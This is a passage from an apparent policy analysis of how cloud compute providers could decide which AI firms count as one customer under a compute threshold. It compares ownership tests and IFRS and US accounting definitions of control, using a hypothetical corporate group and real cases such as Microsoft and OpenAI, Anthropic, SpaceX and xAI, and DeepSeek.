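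The 50 percent test handles B and D better than the 25 percent test did when it multiplied X's or P's stakes. B joins because X can direct most of its votes, and D stays with its 74 percent shareholder. The test does worse on C, which it leaves out even though P can outvote everyone else. If the provider counted C's 300 chips, the group under P would have 1,050 chips, or 16,623,600 TPP, and would cross the threshold without F.

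Sanctions law would have left F out as well if P were the listed party. Restrictions pass down from an owner to the companies it owns, so they would cover A and B but not X or the other company she owns. BIS advises caution with a listed company's parent but does not restrict the parent automatically. Because the borrowed test starts with the listed party, a compute rule has to state that the search starts with the person at the top.

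The tax test can link F to P through their common owner, X. X owns 55 percent of P and all of F, so the overlap is 55 percent and the newer form of the test groups them. The older form does not, because X owns less than 80 percent of P and P's other shareholders own none of F. Tax law's separate test for parents and subsidiaries also often requires 80 percent, and P's 60 percent stake in A would fail it. If every test required 80 percent, all six firms would remain separate customers unless their outside investors also overlapped.

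### When an owner has exactly half

OFAC and BIS both set the threshold at 50 percent or more. Many other tests, including the tax overlap test, require more than 50 percent. The difference affects only companies in which an owner holds exactly half, but two firms commonly use equal joint ventures to share the cost of a project.

Suppose two competing AI companies each own half of a joint lab. Each company rents 300 H100s, and the lab rents 200. If the rule covers ownership of 50 percent or more, the lab counts toward both owners. Adding its chips to each owner's total gives 500 each, or 7,916,000 TPP, which is well below the threshold. If the provider instead merges all linked firms, the competitors and their lab become one customer with 800 chips, or 12,665,600 TPP, and all three face the full check. If the rule requires more than 50 percent, the lab counts toward neither owner and all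 three firms stay separate.

It is reasonable for sanctions to include an owner with exactly half, because a listed company that owns half of a joint venture could well obtain what the venture buys. The rule restricts the venture but not the innocent partner. To ease the rule's first weeks, BIS issued a temporary license for many joint ventures with partners from the United States and friendly countries.

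For compute, "more than 50 percent" puts each firm in at most one group, as a shared allowance requires, because two unconnected owners can't both hold more than half of a company. The drawback is that when two firms own a lab equally, its chips count toward neither, even if one of them supplies the lab's managers and decides what it trains. Neither wording assigns the lab only to the firm that runs it, because both have the same stake.

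The wording doesn't affect the example group as it stands, because nobody in it owns exactly half of anything. But P owns 49 percent of C. If it bought one more point, "50 percent or more" would add C's 300 chips to the group and "more than 50 percent" would not, even though P can already outvote all of C's other shareholders and the purchase wouldn't change that.

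## Applying the accounting control test

Accountants can assign an equally owned lab to the one firm that runs it. Suppose the two competitors that each own half of the joint lab agree that one will appoint three of its five directors. Deloitte's *Appendix D — Voting Interest Entity Model*, a guide to the US rules, works through nearly the same case and gives the voting power to the owner who appoints most of the board. The lab's 200 chips would count with that owner's 300, and the other competitor would still count only its own 300.

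Consolidation depends on control, so accountants have detailed rules for deciding who has it. Companies in many countries follow international standards, while US companies generally follow American ones. The two sets of standards define control differently, and the example group falls in a different tier under each.

### Three conditions

The International Accounting Standards Board issued the international rule, IFRS 10, in 2011, and it took effect in 2013. According to the introduction to the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements*, companies had applied the older standard inconsistently, for example when one company held less than half of another's votes.

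The full text, the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), sets three conditions. An investor controls a firm only if it has all of the following:

- power over the firm, meaning existing rights that let it direct the firm's "relevant activities", which are the ones that significantly affect its returns
- exposure or rights to returns that vary with the firm's performance
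- the ability to use its power to affect those returns

AI training fits the first condition well, because the standard's examples of relevant activities include researching and developing new products. Its examples of decisions about those activities include setting budgets and hiring or dismissing senior managers. The standard counts cost savings and access to proprietary knowledge as returns, along with dividends and changes in the value of the shares, so a company that takes no money out of a lab but uses its techniques has returns from it.

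The third condition excludes agents, who make decisions mainly for someone else's benefit. In one example, a fund manager has wide discretion, earns 1 percent of the fund's assets and 20 percent of its profits each year, and has invested 2 percent of its money. Investors can dismiss him only for breach of contract. He is an agent and does not control the fund, although he might if he had invested 20 percent. The EU's anti-money-laundering rules seemed to make the manager of a fund that owns 25 percent of each of five rival labs a beneficial owner of all five. Under IFRS 10, neither he nor the fund would control any of them, since each lab's founder owns the other 75 percent.

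Only one investor can control a firm, which avoids the overlaps that arise at 25 percent. If several investors must act together to direct the firm, none of them controls it. So if three companies each own a third of a lab and no two have agreed to vote together, the lab's chips count only toward the lab.

Two investors may also direct different activities. In another of the standard's examples, one investor decides everything about developing a medical product and getting it approved, and the other decides everything about making and selling it. The investor that directs the activity with the greatest effect on returns has power. If two companies divided decisions at an AI lab this way, their accountants might conclude that selling the model affected returns more than training it, and the lab would join the seller's group.

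### Rights that count and rights that don't

In judging power, accountants consider only substantive rights, meaning rights that the holder can exercise in practice when decisions have to be made. A right may not be substantive if using it would trigger a large penalty, if the holder can't get the information needed to use it, or if no other managers are able to do the work. For instance, the investors in an AI lab may have the right to dismiss its founder, but accountants might disregard that right if nobody else could run the research.

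The accounting standards also disregard protective rights, which protect a loan or investment without letting the holder run the firm. Examples are a lender's right to seize assets after a missed payment and a minority shareholder's right to approve spending beyond the ordinary course of business. These rights don't give the holder control or prevent anyone else from having it. But a minority shareholder's right to block ordinary business decisions can prevent the majority owner from having control.

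The distinction could decide whether A belongs in P's group. Suppose a shareholders' agreement lets the investors who own the other 40 percent of A veto its annual budget. P then probably doesn't control A, so A's 45 percent of B no longer counts as P's. That would leave P with 10 percent of B and take 450 chips out of the group. If the investors could veto only exceptional spending, such as the purchase of an office building, both firms would stay in P's group. A veto over any training run costing more than a fixed sum is harder to classify, because training is a lab's ordinary business but a very large run may be exceptional.

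Under IFRS 10, an investor with more than half of a firm's votes also has no power over it if a government, court or administrator directs its relevant activities. This looks close to Wingtech's situation at Nexperia, so an accountant applying IFRS 10 could well treat the two firms as separate, even though the 50 percent test counts them as one customer.

An investor that could direct a firm has power over it, even if the investor has never done so. The investment fund that owns most of a weather-model company and a drug-discovery company has power over both, although it leaves the research to their staff.

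### Control with less than half the votes

De facto control exists when an investor below 50 percent has the "practical ability to direct the relevant activities unilaterally". Accountants compare the investor's votes with the size and spread of everyone else's. The standard includes these cases:

| Largest holder's votes | Other holders | Does the largest holder have power? |
|---|---|---|
| 48 percent | Thousands, none above 1 percent | Yes |
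| 45 percent | Two with 26 percent each, three with 1 percent each | No |
| 45 percent | Eleven with 5 percent each | Unclear without more evidence |
| 40 percent | Twelve with 5 percent each | Yes, because a shareholder agreement lets it appoint and remove managers |
| 35 percent | Three with 5 percent each, many with 1 percent or less | No, because holders of 75 percent of the votes take part in meetings |

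The examples establish only the first condition, but a large shareholder normally meets the other two because its dividends and the value of its shares depend on the firm's performance.

Control depends largely on how many other shareholders would have to act together to outvote the largest one. At least 49 small shareholders would have to organize to outvote the holder of 48 percent. Two shareholders with a combined 52 percent could outvote the first holder of 45 percent. Outvoting the second holder of 45 percent would take ten of the eleven other shareholders, but the standard still does not treat the shareholdings alone as conclusive.

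Turnout decides the last case. If *s* is an investor's percentage of all votes and *T* is the percentage cast at a meeting, including its own, the investor can outvote everybody else combined when

*s* > *T* / 2

An investor with 35 percent of the votes can win alone only if turnout is below 70 percent. At 75 percent turnout, the other shareholders cast 40 percent of all votes, so the investor needs some of their support. Winning every recent vote at that turnout would show only that enough of them agreed with it.

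P's 49 percent of C is very close to the first case in the table. No other shareholder has more than 1 percent, and P can win a vote alone unless turnout reaches 98 percent. P therefore probably controls C, unless the small shareholders have agreed to vote together. If C owned 60 percent of another lab, P would control that lab too, although the level-by-level method at 50 percent would not count it.

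When shareholdings don't settle whether an investor controls a firm, accountants look for other evidence. They give most weight to signs that the investor can direct the firm in practice, such as choosing its senior managers without a contractual right to do so, dominating the nominations for its board, or sharing a chief executive with it. Dependence on the investor for money, technology or staff is weaker evidence and is never enough by itself, so a startup does not become a cloud company's subsidiary just because it gets all its chips from that company.

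If the evidence leaves doubt, the investor does not control the firm under the accounting control test. That default makes sense in accounts, where a parent shouldn't report assets it may be unable to direct. In a compute rule, it would treat the firms as separate customers in every doubtful case, which raises the risk of failing to combine firms that should count as one.

### Options and friendly shareholders

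An option to buy shares or a loan convertible into shares gives its holder no votes until the holder exercises or converts it. IFRS 10 still counts those votes if the right to them is substantive. An investor with 40 percent of the votes and a substantive option on another 20 percent is likely to have power.

The price at which an investor can acquire more shares matters a great deal in deciding who has power. In one example, an investor with 30 percent may buy half of the majority owner's 70 percent at any time in the next two years, which would give it 65 percent. The majority owner keeps power because the fixed price is far above what the shares are worth and will probably stay there. In another example, three investors each hold a third of the votes, and one of them can convert a loan into enough shares to reach 60 percent. Converting would cost somewhat more than the shares are worth,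 but that investor is in a closely related business and would gain from combining the two, so it has power even before it converts.

Suppose D's 74 percent shareholder sold P an option to buy 30 points of its stake at an attractive price. P would have 26 percent of the votes and could raise that to 56 percent at any time. IFRS 10 would probably add D to the group at once, bringing the total to 1,250 chips, or 19,790,000 TPP. A share register would still show P with 26 percent. Providers would have to ask customers separately about options and convertible loans, which startups often use to raise money.

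An investor must also consider friendly shareholders, or "de facto agents", who act on its behalf even without a contract. The standard lists possible agents, including relatives and other related parties, anyone who received the shares as a gift or loan from the investor, and anyone who has promised not to sell without the investor's approval. A person on the list counts as an agent only if the investor can direct them to act on its behalf, which an outsider will find hard to establish.

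### The US voting model

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the US standards, says the usual condition for consolidating a company is that the parent owns more than 50 percent of its voting shares, directly or indirectly (FASB, 2015). This test is called the voting model and is in a part of the US rules called ASC 810. Before applying it, accountants must rule out that the company is a variable interest entity, which can be consolidated on other grounds, often contracts.

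Under the voting model too, an investor with less than 50 percent of the votes can have control through a contract, a lease, an agreement with other shareholders or a court order. It can't have control just because the remaining votes are widely dispersed. Deloitte's *Appendix G — Comparison of U.S. GAAP and IFRS Accounting Standards* gives the example of an investor with 46 percent of the votes when thousands of others have no more than 1 percent each. Under IFRS 10, that investor can have power on those facts alone. Deloitte notes that the US rules have no concept of de facto power.

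Under US rules, a majority owner is presumed to have control unless minority shareholders have "substantive participating rights", which let them block significant decisions in the ordinary course of business. PwC gives rights over the budget as an example. The investors' veto over A's budget would therefore stop P from consolidating A, much as it would under IFRS 10.

US accountants usually ignore options unless the holder could get the extra votes at little or no cost. P's attractive option on D would probably not count, because P would have to pay more than a token price for the shares. A company using the voting model also does not have to count shares held by its related parties, unless it controls those parties or has an agreement to vote their shares.

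The control test applies to indirect stakes one level at a time. In an example from Deloitte, a company owns 49 percent of a second company, and each of them owns 40 percent of a third. Multiplying and adding the stakes gives the first company 59.6 percent of the third, but it controls neither of the others because it cannot decide how the second will vote. In another example, an investor owns 60 percent of one partnership and 10 percent of another, and the first partnership owns 49 percent of the second. This is nearly the pattern of P, A and B, and the investor consolidates both partnerships.

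### The equity method

A company may have a real say in another firm without controlling it. Accountants call this significant influence and usually presume it when the company holds about 20 percent or more of the votes, although evidence can overturn the presumption. The investor then uses the equity method, reporting its stake as a single item instead of adding the other firm's assets and debts to its own. The item normally starts at the price the investor paid. The investor then adds its share of the firm's profits and subtracts its share of losses and the dividends it receives.

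If D made a profit of $100, P would add $26 to the value of its stake. Microsoft has used this approach, called the equity method, for its stake in OpenAI. If P controlled D, P's accounts would instead include all of D's revenue and costs and show the outside owner's share of the profit separately.

The equity method cannot replace a grouping test. In the example group, P would probably use it for D under both sets of standards, and also for C under the US voting model. A provider that merged every firm on P's list of equity-method investments would correctly add C but wrongly add D. The provider can still use the list to decide which firms to ask about.

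### The example group under both standards

The table assumes that none of the firms is a variable interest entity and that no minority investor has a veto over ordinary decisions.

| Firm | H100s | Votes P can direct | IFRS 10 | US voting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 300 | – | Parent | Parent |
| A | 250 | 60% | Consolidated | Consolidated |
| B | 200 | 55% | Consolidated | Consolidated |
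| C | 300 | 49% | Probably consolidated | Equity method |
| D | 200 | 26% | Equity method | Equity method |
| F | 150 | 0% | Not in P's accounts | Not in P's accounts |
| **Chips in P's group** | | | **1,050** | **750** |
| **Aggregate TPP** | | | **16,623,600** | **11,874,000** |

The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP, so the group gets the full check under IFRS 10 but falls eight chips short under the US voting model. The firms are the same in both columns. A rule that told providers to group "consolidated subsidiaries" would treat two identical groups differently if one reported under IFRS and the other under US GAAP. FASB has so far chosen not to align its consolidation rules with the international ones, so a rule-maker can't expect the difference to disappear. To treat such groups alike, it would have to set one definition of control for every customer, and some customers would then need an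 assessment that their accounts don't contain.

For this group, the US voting model gives the same result as the 50 percent test applied from P. IFRS 10 more closely reflects who elects the boards, since it adds C and leaves out D. But including C is a matter of judgment. If C's small shareholders formed an association and began to vote together, P might lose control of C without selling a share.

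### Firms that group accounts leave out

Neither standard includes F in the group. X controls both P and F, but IFRS 10 requires group accounts only from a parent that is an entity, and X is a person. P's accounts therefore cover P, A, B and C, while F's cover only F. In 2010, under the previous standard, the committee that interprets international standards considered a request for guidance on whether accounts could combine a selection of firms under common control, but it did not take up the issue.

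The gap depends on how X holds her shares, a choice that has nothing to do with AI. If she held P and F through a holding company, that company would be the parent, and its IFRS accounts would cover P, A, B, C and F, which together rent 1,200 chips, or 18,998,400 TPP. X would still run the same firms in the same way. Another international standard, IAS 24, helps a little by requiring a company to name its ultimate controlling party. P's and F's accounts should both name X, but the provider would have to get both sets and notice the match.

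Investment funds create a second gap. Under IFRS 10, an investment entity raises money from investors to manage it for them, promises to invest only for income or growth in value, and measures its investments at fair value, roughly what they would sell for. Such an entity generally doesn't consolidate the firms it controls but reports each one at fair value. Deloitte describes a similar exception for investment companies in the United States.

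The exception sometimes gives the right answer for compute. The fund that owns the weather-model and drug-discovery companies would report two investments, and a provider that followed its accounts would treat them as two customers. But suppose another fund owns 60 percent of each of two language-model labs, which rent 400 H100s each. The fund may give both labs strategic advice, choose firms in the same industry so that they benefit each other, and let them trade with each other without losing its status. If it used its votes to put the labs on a joint project, it would still report two investments. A provider that followed its accounts would see two customers below the threshold, although the project would have 12,665,600 TPP behind it.

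A fund loses the exception if it or another company in its group gets benefits from an investment that outsiders can't have, such as an exclusive right to buy a lab's technology. A parent that is not an investment entity must consolidate everything its investment subsidiary controls, so if a technology company's venture arm controlled the two labs, the company would have to consolidate both.

A rule-maker could use the accounting definition of control without the exception, since the fund has power over the firms even when it doesn't have to consolidate them. The two language-model labs would then count as one customer, but the weather and drug-discovery companies would be grouped with them.

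### Accounts as evidence

The main advantage of using accounts is that someone with access to the contracts has already judged who controls whom. Under IFRS 10, the investor makes that judgment, and if the accounts are audited, an outside auditor has also reviewed it. A compute provider doesn't have the staff or the right to read every shareholders' agreement and loan contract in a customer's group, but it can read a list of subsidiaries in an afternoon.

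The list may be out of date, however. Suppose P's financial year ends on 31 December and it buys its 60 percent of A in January 2027. The first annual accounts to include A would be those for 2027, published in 2028, and A could finish a three-month training run long before then. But P must begin consolidating A on the day it gains control and must reassess control when the facts change, so its finance staff should know in January that A belongs on the list. A provider could ask them for the current list instead of waiting for the published one.

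Many private companies, including most in the United States, don't have to publish their accounts, and a young AI lab may have no audited accounts at all. IFRS 10 also excuses an unlisted parent in the middle of a group from preparing consolidated accounts if its other owners don't object and a company above it publishes consolidated accounts under the international standards. A provider should therefore ask for accounts from the highest company that prepares them, because P's own accounts might cover only P.

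According to PwC, US private companies may choose not to apply the rules on variable interest entities to firms under common control, if neither the parent nor the other firm is a public business entity. Founder-owned groups are the most likely to qualify, and the choice can let them leave out of their accounts firms they would otherwise have to include because of contracts.

Consolidated accounts may also leave out small subsidiaries, because the materiality standard lets accountants and auditors overlook omissions too small to influence a reader's decisions. A subsidiary that rents 200 chips may be immaterial to a large industrial company, yet those chips could take the group over a compute threshold. Consolidated accounts also cancel out sales between members of the group. If P rented 550 chips and passed 250 of them on to A for a fee, the fee would disappear from the group's figures,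 and nobody could tell from them which firm had used the compute.

The accounts sometimes also show why a firm is missing from them. When minority rights prevent a majority owner from consolidating a firm, PwC advises the owner to consider disclosing what those rights are, how often the minority can use them and how the two sides would resolve a deadlock. If A were missing from P's accounts, a provider could check them for the budget veto, then ask who decides what A trains when P and the investors disagree.

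## Testing each threshold against who directs AI training

A list of subsidiaries shows which companies' boards a parent can choose. Boards rarely decide when a training run starts, so the list is only indirect evidence of who directs the training. To find out how often each test is right, a provider needs to try it on real companies and compare the results with evidence, other than share ownership, of who directs their training.

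### Four signs of direction

Whoever directs a training run has to make decisions that leave a record. A provider or an auditor can look for four of them:

- Who approves the run and its budget. The evidence is a signed order for compute, a budget or the minutes of a meeting.
- Who hires the training team and can dismiss it. Employment contracts and an organization chart show this.
- Who can start or stop jobs on the account. The provider already has the list of users and their permissions.
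- Who receives the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and decides whether to release it. Storage logs show where the files went, and license agreements show who may use them.

The signs can point to different firms. A contractor may start and stop jobs for a client that makes every important decision, and a licensee may receive the weights without any say in the training. Control over money and staff is better evidence, because someone who can refuse the budget or dismiss the team can usually influence the other decisions too. The comparison below therefore treats two firms as one customer if the same people approve the runs and can dismiss the team at both, and uses the other two signs in doubtful cases. A rule-maker concerned mainly with where a dangerous model ends up might reasonably treat receipt of the weights as the most important sign.

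The sign about starting and stopping jobs has to refer to rights that a customer grants inside its own account, even when the provider is also a shareholder. Every cloud provider can cut off any customer, and if that counted as stopping jobs, each provider would direct all of its customers' training. Companies rarely publish the rights they grant, so this sign is blank for every pair of firms below.

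The 25 and 50 percent tests apply as they did to the example group, starting from companies as well as people and taking one owner at a time. Both count shares unless the text mentions votes. The accounting-control test is met if one firm would include the other in its consolidated accounts.

Most of these firms use far more than the 758 H100s that make up 12,000,000 TPP, so they would face the full check whether or not a provider merged them. But smaller firms can copy their ownership structures, and merging may determine which tier those firms fall into.

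### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's annual report for the year to 30 June 2026 describes its stake in OpenAI as an "approximate 25% interest", which is too imprecise to settle a 25 percent test. A provider would count the two companies as one customer at 25.2 percent but not at 24.8 percent, and the rounded figure fits both.

The exact figure would also depend on how Microsoft counts. Its 25 percent stake in OpenAI is on an "as-converted" basis, which treats securities that can turn into ordinary shares as if they already had. Microsoft works out its share of OpenAI's profit or loss by calculating how much it would receive if OpenAI paid out its net assets, and recording the change in that amount. It doesn't use the 25 percent for this because its liquidation rights differ from its ownership interest.

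Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized as a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. That share has since fallen, partly because other investors put in money. Microsoft stayed out of a February 2026 funding round that could bring OpenAI as much as $110 billion, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft skipped OpenAI’s 110B raise and says 'we’re still good'*. The two companies said in a joint statement that the new investments did not change the terms between them. Even so, a provider using the 25 percent test might have had to start treating them as separate customers that year because of other investors' money.

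OpenAI looks independent of Microsoft on budget and staff. Its nonprofit foundation appoints the board. The clearest public evidence on hiring is from November 2023, when OpenAI had an older structure and the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking Microsoft. Microsoft could not prevent the dismissal, but it helped bring him back within days by offering jobs to him and his staff.

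Access to the model weights, by contrast, favors counting Microsoft and OpenAI as one customer. Microsoft received extensive rights to what OpenAI developed in return for computing capacity, according to Trend's *OpenAI beendet exklusive Partnerschaft mit Microsoft*. The February statement left the companies' intellectual-property arrangement unchanged. Microsoft may therefore use technology from training runs that it did not approve. This looks like a license, so a provider that combined firms based only on access to weights would probably be wrong to combine these two.

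Microsoft is also a very large supplier to OpenAI, which ordered $250 billion of computing capacity from it in autumn 2025, Trend reports. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its dealings with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. A supplier that large can affect what OpenAI can afford to train, but selling compute is different from approving a training run.

The 50 percent test treats Microsoft and OpenAI as separate customers, which seems right. The accounting-control test does too. Microsoft uses the equity method for OpenAI. It would have to consolidate a variable interest entity only if it had both the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's economic performance and a potentially significant share of its gains or losses, and it concluded that it does not meet that test for any such entity. Its auditor, Deloitte & Touche, did not list OpenAI among the matters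 that had required especially difficult judgments, which were revenue recognition and uncertain tax positions.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company and Google held 13.4 percent, all in non-voting shares, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg 2026). Neither investor reaches 25 or 50 percent, and neither has votes with which to control Anthropic. Under all three tests, both investors count as separate from Anthropic.

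The 25 percent test nearly gives a different answer. Amazon also holds notes that it can convert into shares, and converting all of them would raise its stake in Anthropic to 23.6 percent. It may convert only while its stake is at or below 12 percent, a limit it has chosen not to waive. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) puts the ceiling on Google's stake at 14.99 percent.

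If a provider lowered its threshold to 15 percent, it would merge Amazon and Anthropic only if it counted the notes. Without them, Amazon's stake would fall 0.4 points short. A 10 percent threshold would link Anthropic to both Amazon and Google. If the provider then merged all linked firms, Amazon and Google would become one customer, although they sell competing models and rent out competing chips.

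The four signs support keeping them apart. Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer at Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Its influence comes through money and hardware. Amazon has agreed to lend up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps, each tied to a computing capacity target, and it built the Rainier data center campus for training and running Anthropic's models. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $121.3 billion with Google, whether or not it uses the compute. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as Lichtenberg reports, that the cloud companies may put their own needs or those of other customers first. They could therefore delay a training run, and perhaps limit its size, without having any right to approve it.

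Anthropic's seven co-founders and a trust hold the formal power. On 30 September 2026, each founder held between 241 and 245 million ordinary shares, according to the list reproduced in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is less than 2 percent of the company each, and about 13 percent together. But a company they jointly own holds a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds another special share. It lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). Neither special share carries any right to profits.

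A provider trying to identify who is in charge would find no one by counting shares at 25 or 50 percent. Counting votes would identify the founders' company, which chooses only a minority of the board. Neither count would identify the trustees. Even they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, so they exercise power over the training team through the directors they choose.

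Accounting rules probably wouldn't identify the trust as Anthropic's controller either, because IFRS 10 requires an investor to have returns as well as power, and the trust's share carries no economic rights. Nasdaq's rules define control more broadly and treat Anthropic as a "controlled company", which KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* attributes to the trust's power over the board.

This does no harm while the trust has power over only one lab. But if the same trustees could elect most of the board at a second lab, and each lab rented 400 H100s, the labs would together have 12,665,600 TPP. A provider using shares or accounting control would still count them as two customers, each below the threshold. The EU's anti-money-laundering definition would do better, because it counts the right to appoint or remove most of a board as control.

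The voting arrangement can also change without a sale of shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, the special share follows the public shareholders' vote. A provider that wants to know who controls such a lab therefore has to track resignations as well as share sales.

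### Meta and Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares and labels the data that other companies use to train models. Press reports at the time described Meta's shares as non-voting. Meta therefore has no say in electing Scale's directors, although P can choose C's board with the same percentage.

A provider using the 25 percent test would merge Meta and Scale if it counted shares, but not if it counted votes. The 50 percent test also keeps them apart, but only by one point and for a poor reason. If Meta had bought 51 percent in the same non-voting shares, a provider counting shares would have merged the two, with no change in who ran Scale. Under the accounting-control test, Meta would not consolidate Scale on votes alone either.

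The stronger link between the companies is Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, who left to lead Meta's AI work and kept a seat on Scale's board. He has a large say over training at Meta but only one of several votes on Scale's board. That vote alone does not let him approve Scale's budget or dismiss its staff, so the two companies are probably separate, although Scale does not publish who approves its training runs. If they are separate, merging them at 25 percent would be a false merge.

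### Companies with the same person at the top

Elon Musk's SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026 and later that year bought Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool. Under all three tests, the three firms count as one customer. There is no public information on how much freedom Cursor's managers still have over their own training, but SpaceX can replace them, so merging the firms is right under the standard used here.

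Tesla is a harder case. It trains its own models for driving and for robots, and Musk is chief executive of both Tesla and SpaceX. He held less than 25 percent of Tesla, according to its 2025 proxy statement. Tesla agreed in January 2026 to invest about $2 billion in xAI, which left it with a small holding in SpaceX after the merger. Tesla and SpaceX count as separate customers under all three tests, because no owner reaches 25 percent of both companies and neither company consolidates the other.

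There is public evidence that Musk has directed compute at both companies. In June 2024 CNBC reported, citing internal Nvidia emails, that he had told Nvidia to send 12,000 H100s reserved for Tesla to his social media company X instead. Musk answered that Tesla had nowhere to switch them on. Those chips total 189,984,000 TPP, nearly 16 times the threshold. Moving them between companies is a decision about a training budget, the first of the four signs.

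Counting the two companies as one customer would probably be right, because the same man can approve the spending and dismiss the team at both, even though Tesla has its own board, its own engineers and outside shareholders who can sue if its resources serve someone else. The US bank rule would link the companies only if both named him under its control prong.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, resembles firm F in the example group. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls High-Flyer, a hedge fund that financed DeepSeek's research and had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before US export controls began. Chinese corporate records, as reporters described them in early 2025, showed that Liang himself held about 84 percent of DeepSeek, mostly through a partnership, although press accounts often call the company a High-Flyer subsidiary.

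If that is still so, a provider that starts its ownership chart from Liang counts the two firms as one customer at both 25 and 50 percent. A provider that starts from High-Flyer finds no shareholding that links them. Unless contracts give High-Flyer control of DeepSeek, the accounting-control test doesn't link them either, because Liang is a person and neither firm is the other's parent. Neither firm publishes accounts that would settle the question.

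The merge looks right because Liang runs DeepSeek, his hedge fund paid for it, and he appears as an author on its research papers. The weights are poor evidence here because DeepSeek has published those of its main models for anyone to download. When a developer publishes its weights, the only useful part of the fourth sign is who decides whether to release them.

### Alibaba and Moonshot AI

Alibaba's annual report for the year to March 2024 listed a stake of about 36 percent in Moonshot AI, a Beijing lab that makes the Kimi models. A compute provider would count the two as one customer under the 25 percent test but not under the 50 percent test. Under the accounting-control test, it would also count them separately unless a contract gave Alibaba more power over Moonshot, because Alibaba reports under US accounting rules, which do not treat 36 percent of the votes alone as control.

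Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, runs the company, and its Kimi models compete with Alibaba's Qwen models. Part of Alibaba's investment was reportedly in credits for its cloud service. The credits give Alibaba some influence over Moonshot's budget, much as Microsoft and Amazon have over the labs they supply, but a customer normally decides what to run with its credits. Whether Alibaba obtained any vetoes with its shares is not public. On what is known, counting the two as one customer would be a false merge.

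Moonshot has since raised more money from other investors, so Alibaba's percentage has probably fallen. If Alibaba bought nothing more, new investors would need about 31 percent of the company to bring Alibaba's 36 percent stake below 25 percent, since 36 percent of the remaining 69 percent is 24.8 percent. The provider would then separate the two firms, but the original merge would still have been wrong.

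### The verdicts

The table gives the latest stakes known. "Right" means that the test agrees with the four signs, as far as public evidence goes.

| Firms | Stake and date | Do the same people direct training? | 25 percent | 50 percent | Accounting control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, OpenAI | About 25%, June 2026 | Apparently not. Not public: exact stake | False merge at 25% or above, otherwise right | Right | Right |
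| Amazon, Anthropic | 14.6%, no votes, November 2026 | No sign of it | Right | Right | Right |
| Google, Anthropic | 13.4%, no votes, November 2026 | No sign of it | Right | Right | Right |
| Meta, Scale AI | 49%, reportedly no votes, June 2025 | Probably not. Not public: who approves Scale's runs | False merge by shares, right by votes | Right | Right |
| SpaceX, xAI | Acquired February 2026 | Yes | Right | Right | Right |
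| SpaceX, Cursor | Acquired 2026 | SpaceX can replace the managers. Not public: who approves runs | Probably right | Probably right | Probably right |
| SpaceX, Tesla | Musk below 25% of Tesla, 2025 | Probably. Not public: who approves most runs | Missed merge | Missed merge | Missed merge |
| High-Flyer, DeepSeek | Liang about 84% of DeepSeek, early 2025 | Yes, on public accounts. Not public: accounts and contracts | Right if the chart starts from Liang | Right if the chart starts from Liang | Missed merge |
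| Alibaba, Moonshot AI | About 36%, March 2024 | Apparently not. Not public: current stake and vetoes | False merge on the 2024 stake | Right | Right |

The 50 percent test does best, with one probable error in nine pairs, if the provider traces ownership starting from people. But the sample favors this test, because Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Alibaba all invested in labs that someone else ran, and all held half or less, often in nonvoting shares. No pair includes a company that dominates another with a large minority of the votes, as P dominates C. How often the test would fail in practice depends on how common such dominance is.

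### How often control sits below half

Economists have studied this mostly among listed companies. In *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1999) traced the owners of the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 rich economies. They treated a company as controlled if one ultimate owner had at least 20 percent of the votes, directly or through a chain, because they considered that share usually enough for control. Only 36 percent of the companies had no such owner. Families controlled 30 percent and governments 18 percent. When they lowered the threshold to 10 percent, the share without a controlling owner fell to 24 percent.

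The study assumes that an owner with at least 20 percent of the votes controls the company. It treats a family with 22 percent the same as one with 70 percent, although the 22 percent holder might lose every contested vote. So the study shows that large owners are common, but it doesn't measure how many of them control a company with less than half the votes. Its data on management bear more directly on who directs a company. In at least 69 percent of the family-controlled companies, family members also took part in management, which puts them in a position to hire and dismiss.

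Aminadav and Papaioannou (2020), in *Corporate Control around the World*, addressed the weakness of a fixed threshold by looking at the other shareholders as well as the largest. They covered tens of thousands of listed companies in 127 countries between 2004 and 2012. They counted a holder of more than half the votes as controlling. For smaller holders they used the Shapley-Shubik index, a game-theory measure of how often a voter is decisive.

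To calculate the index, suppose the shareholders join a proposal one at a time, in random order. The shareholder who brings the total past 50 percent is decisive for that order, and a shareholder's score is the fraction of all possible orders in which they are decisive. If there is one large holder and *m* small holders of equal size, the large holder is equally likely to join after any number of small holders from 0 to *m*, so there are *m* + 1 equally likely cases to check.

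In C, P has 49 percent. Suppose 51 other shareholders have 1 percent each. P is decisive if between 2 and 50 of them have joined before it, which is 49 of the 52 cases, or 94 percent. The same calculation works for two of the IFRS 10 examples with a 45 percent holder:

- With eleven others at 5 percent, the large holder is decisive in 9 cases out of 12, or 75 percent.
- With two others at 26 percent and three at 1 percent, any two of the three biggest holders can win together and no one can win alone, so each of them scores 33 percent.

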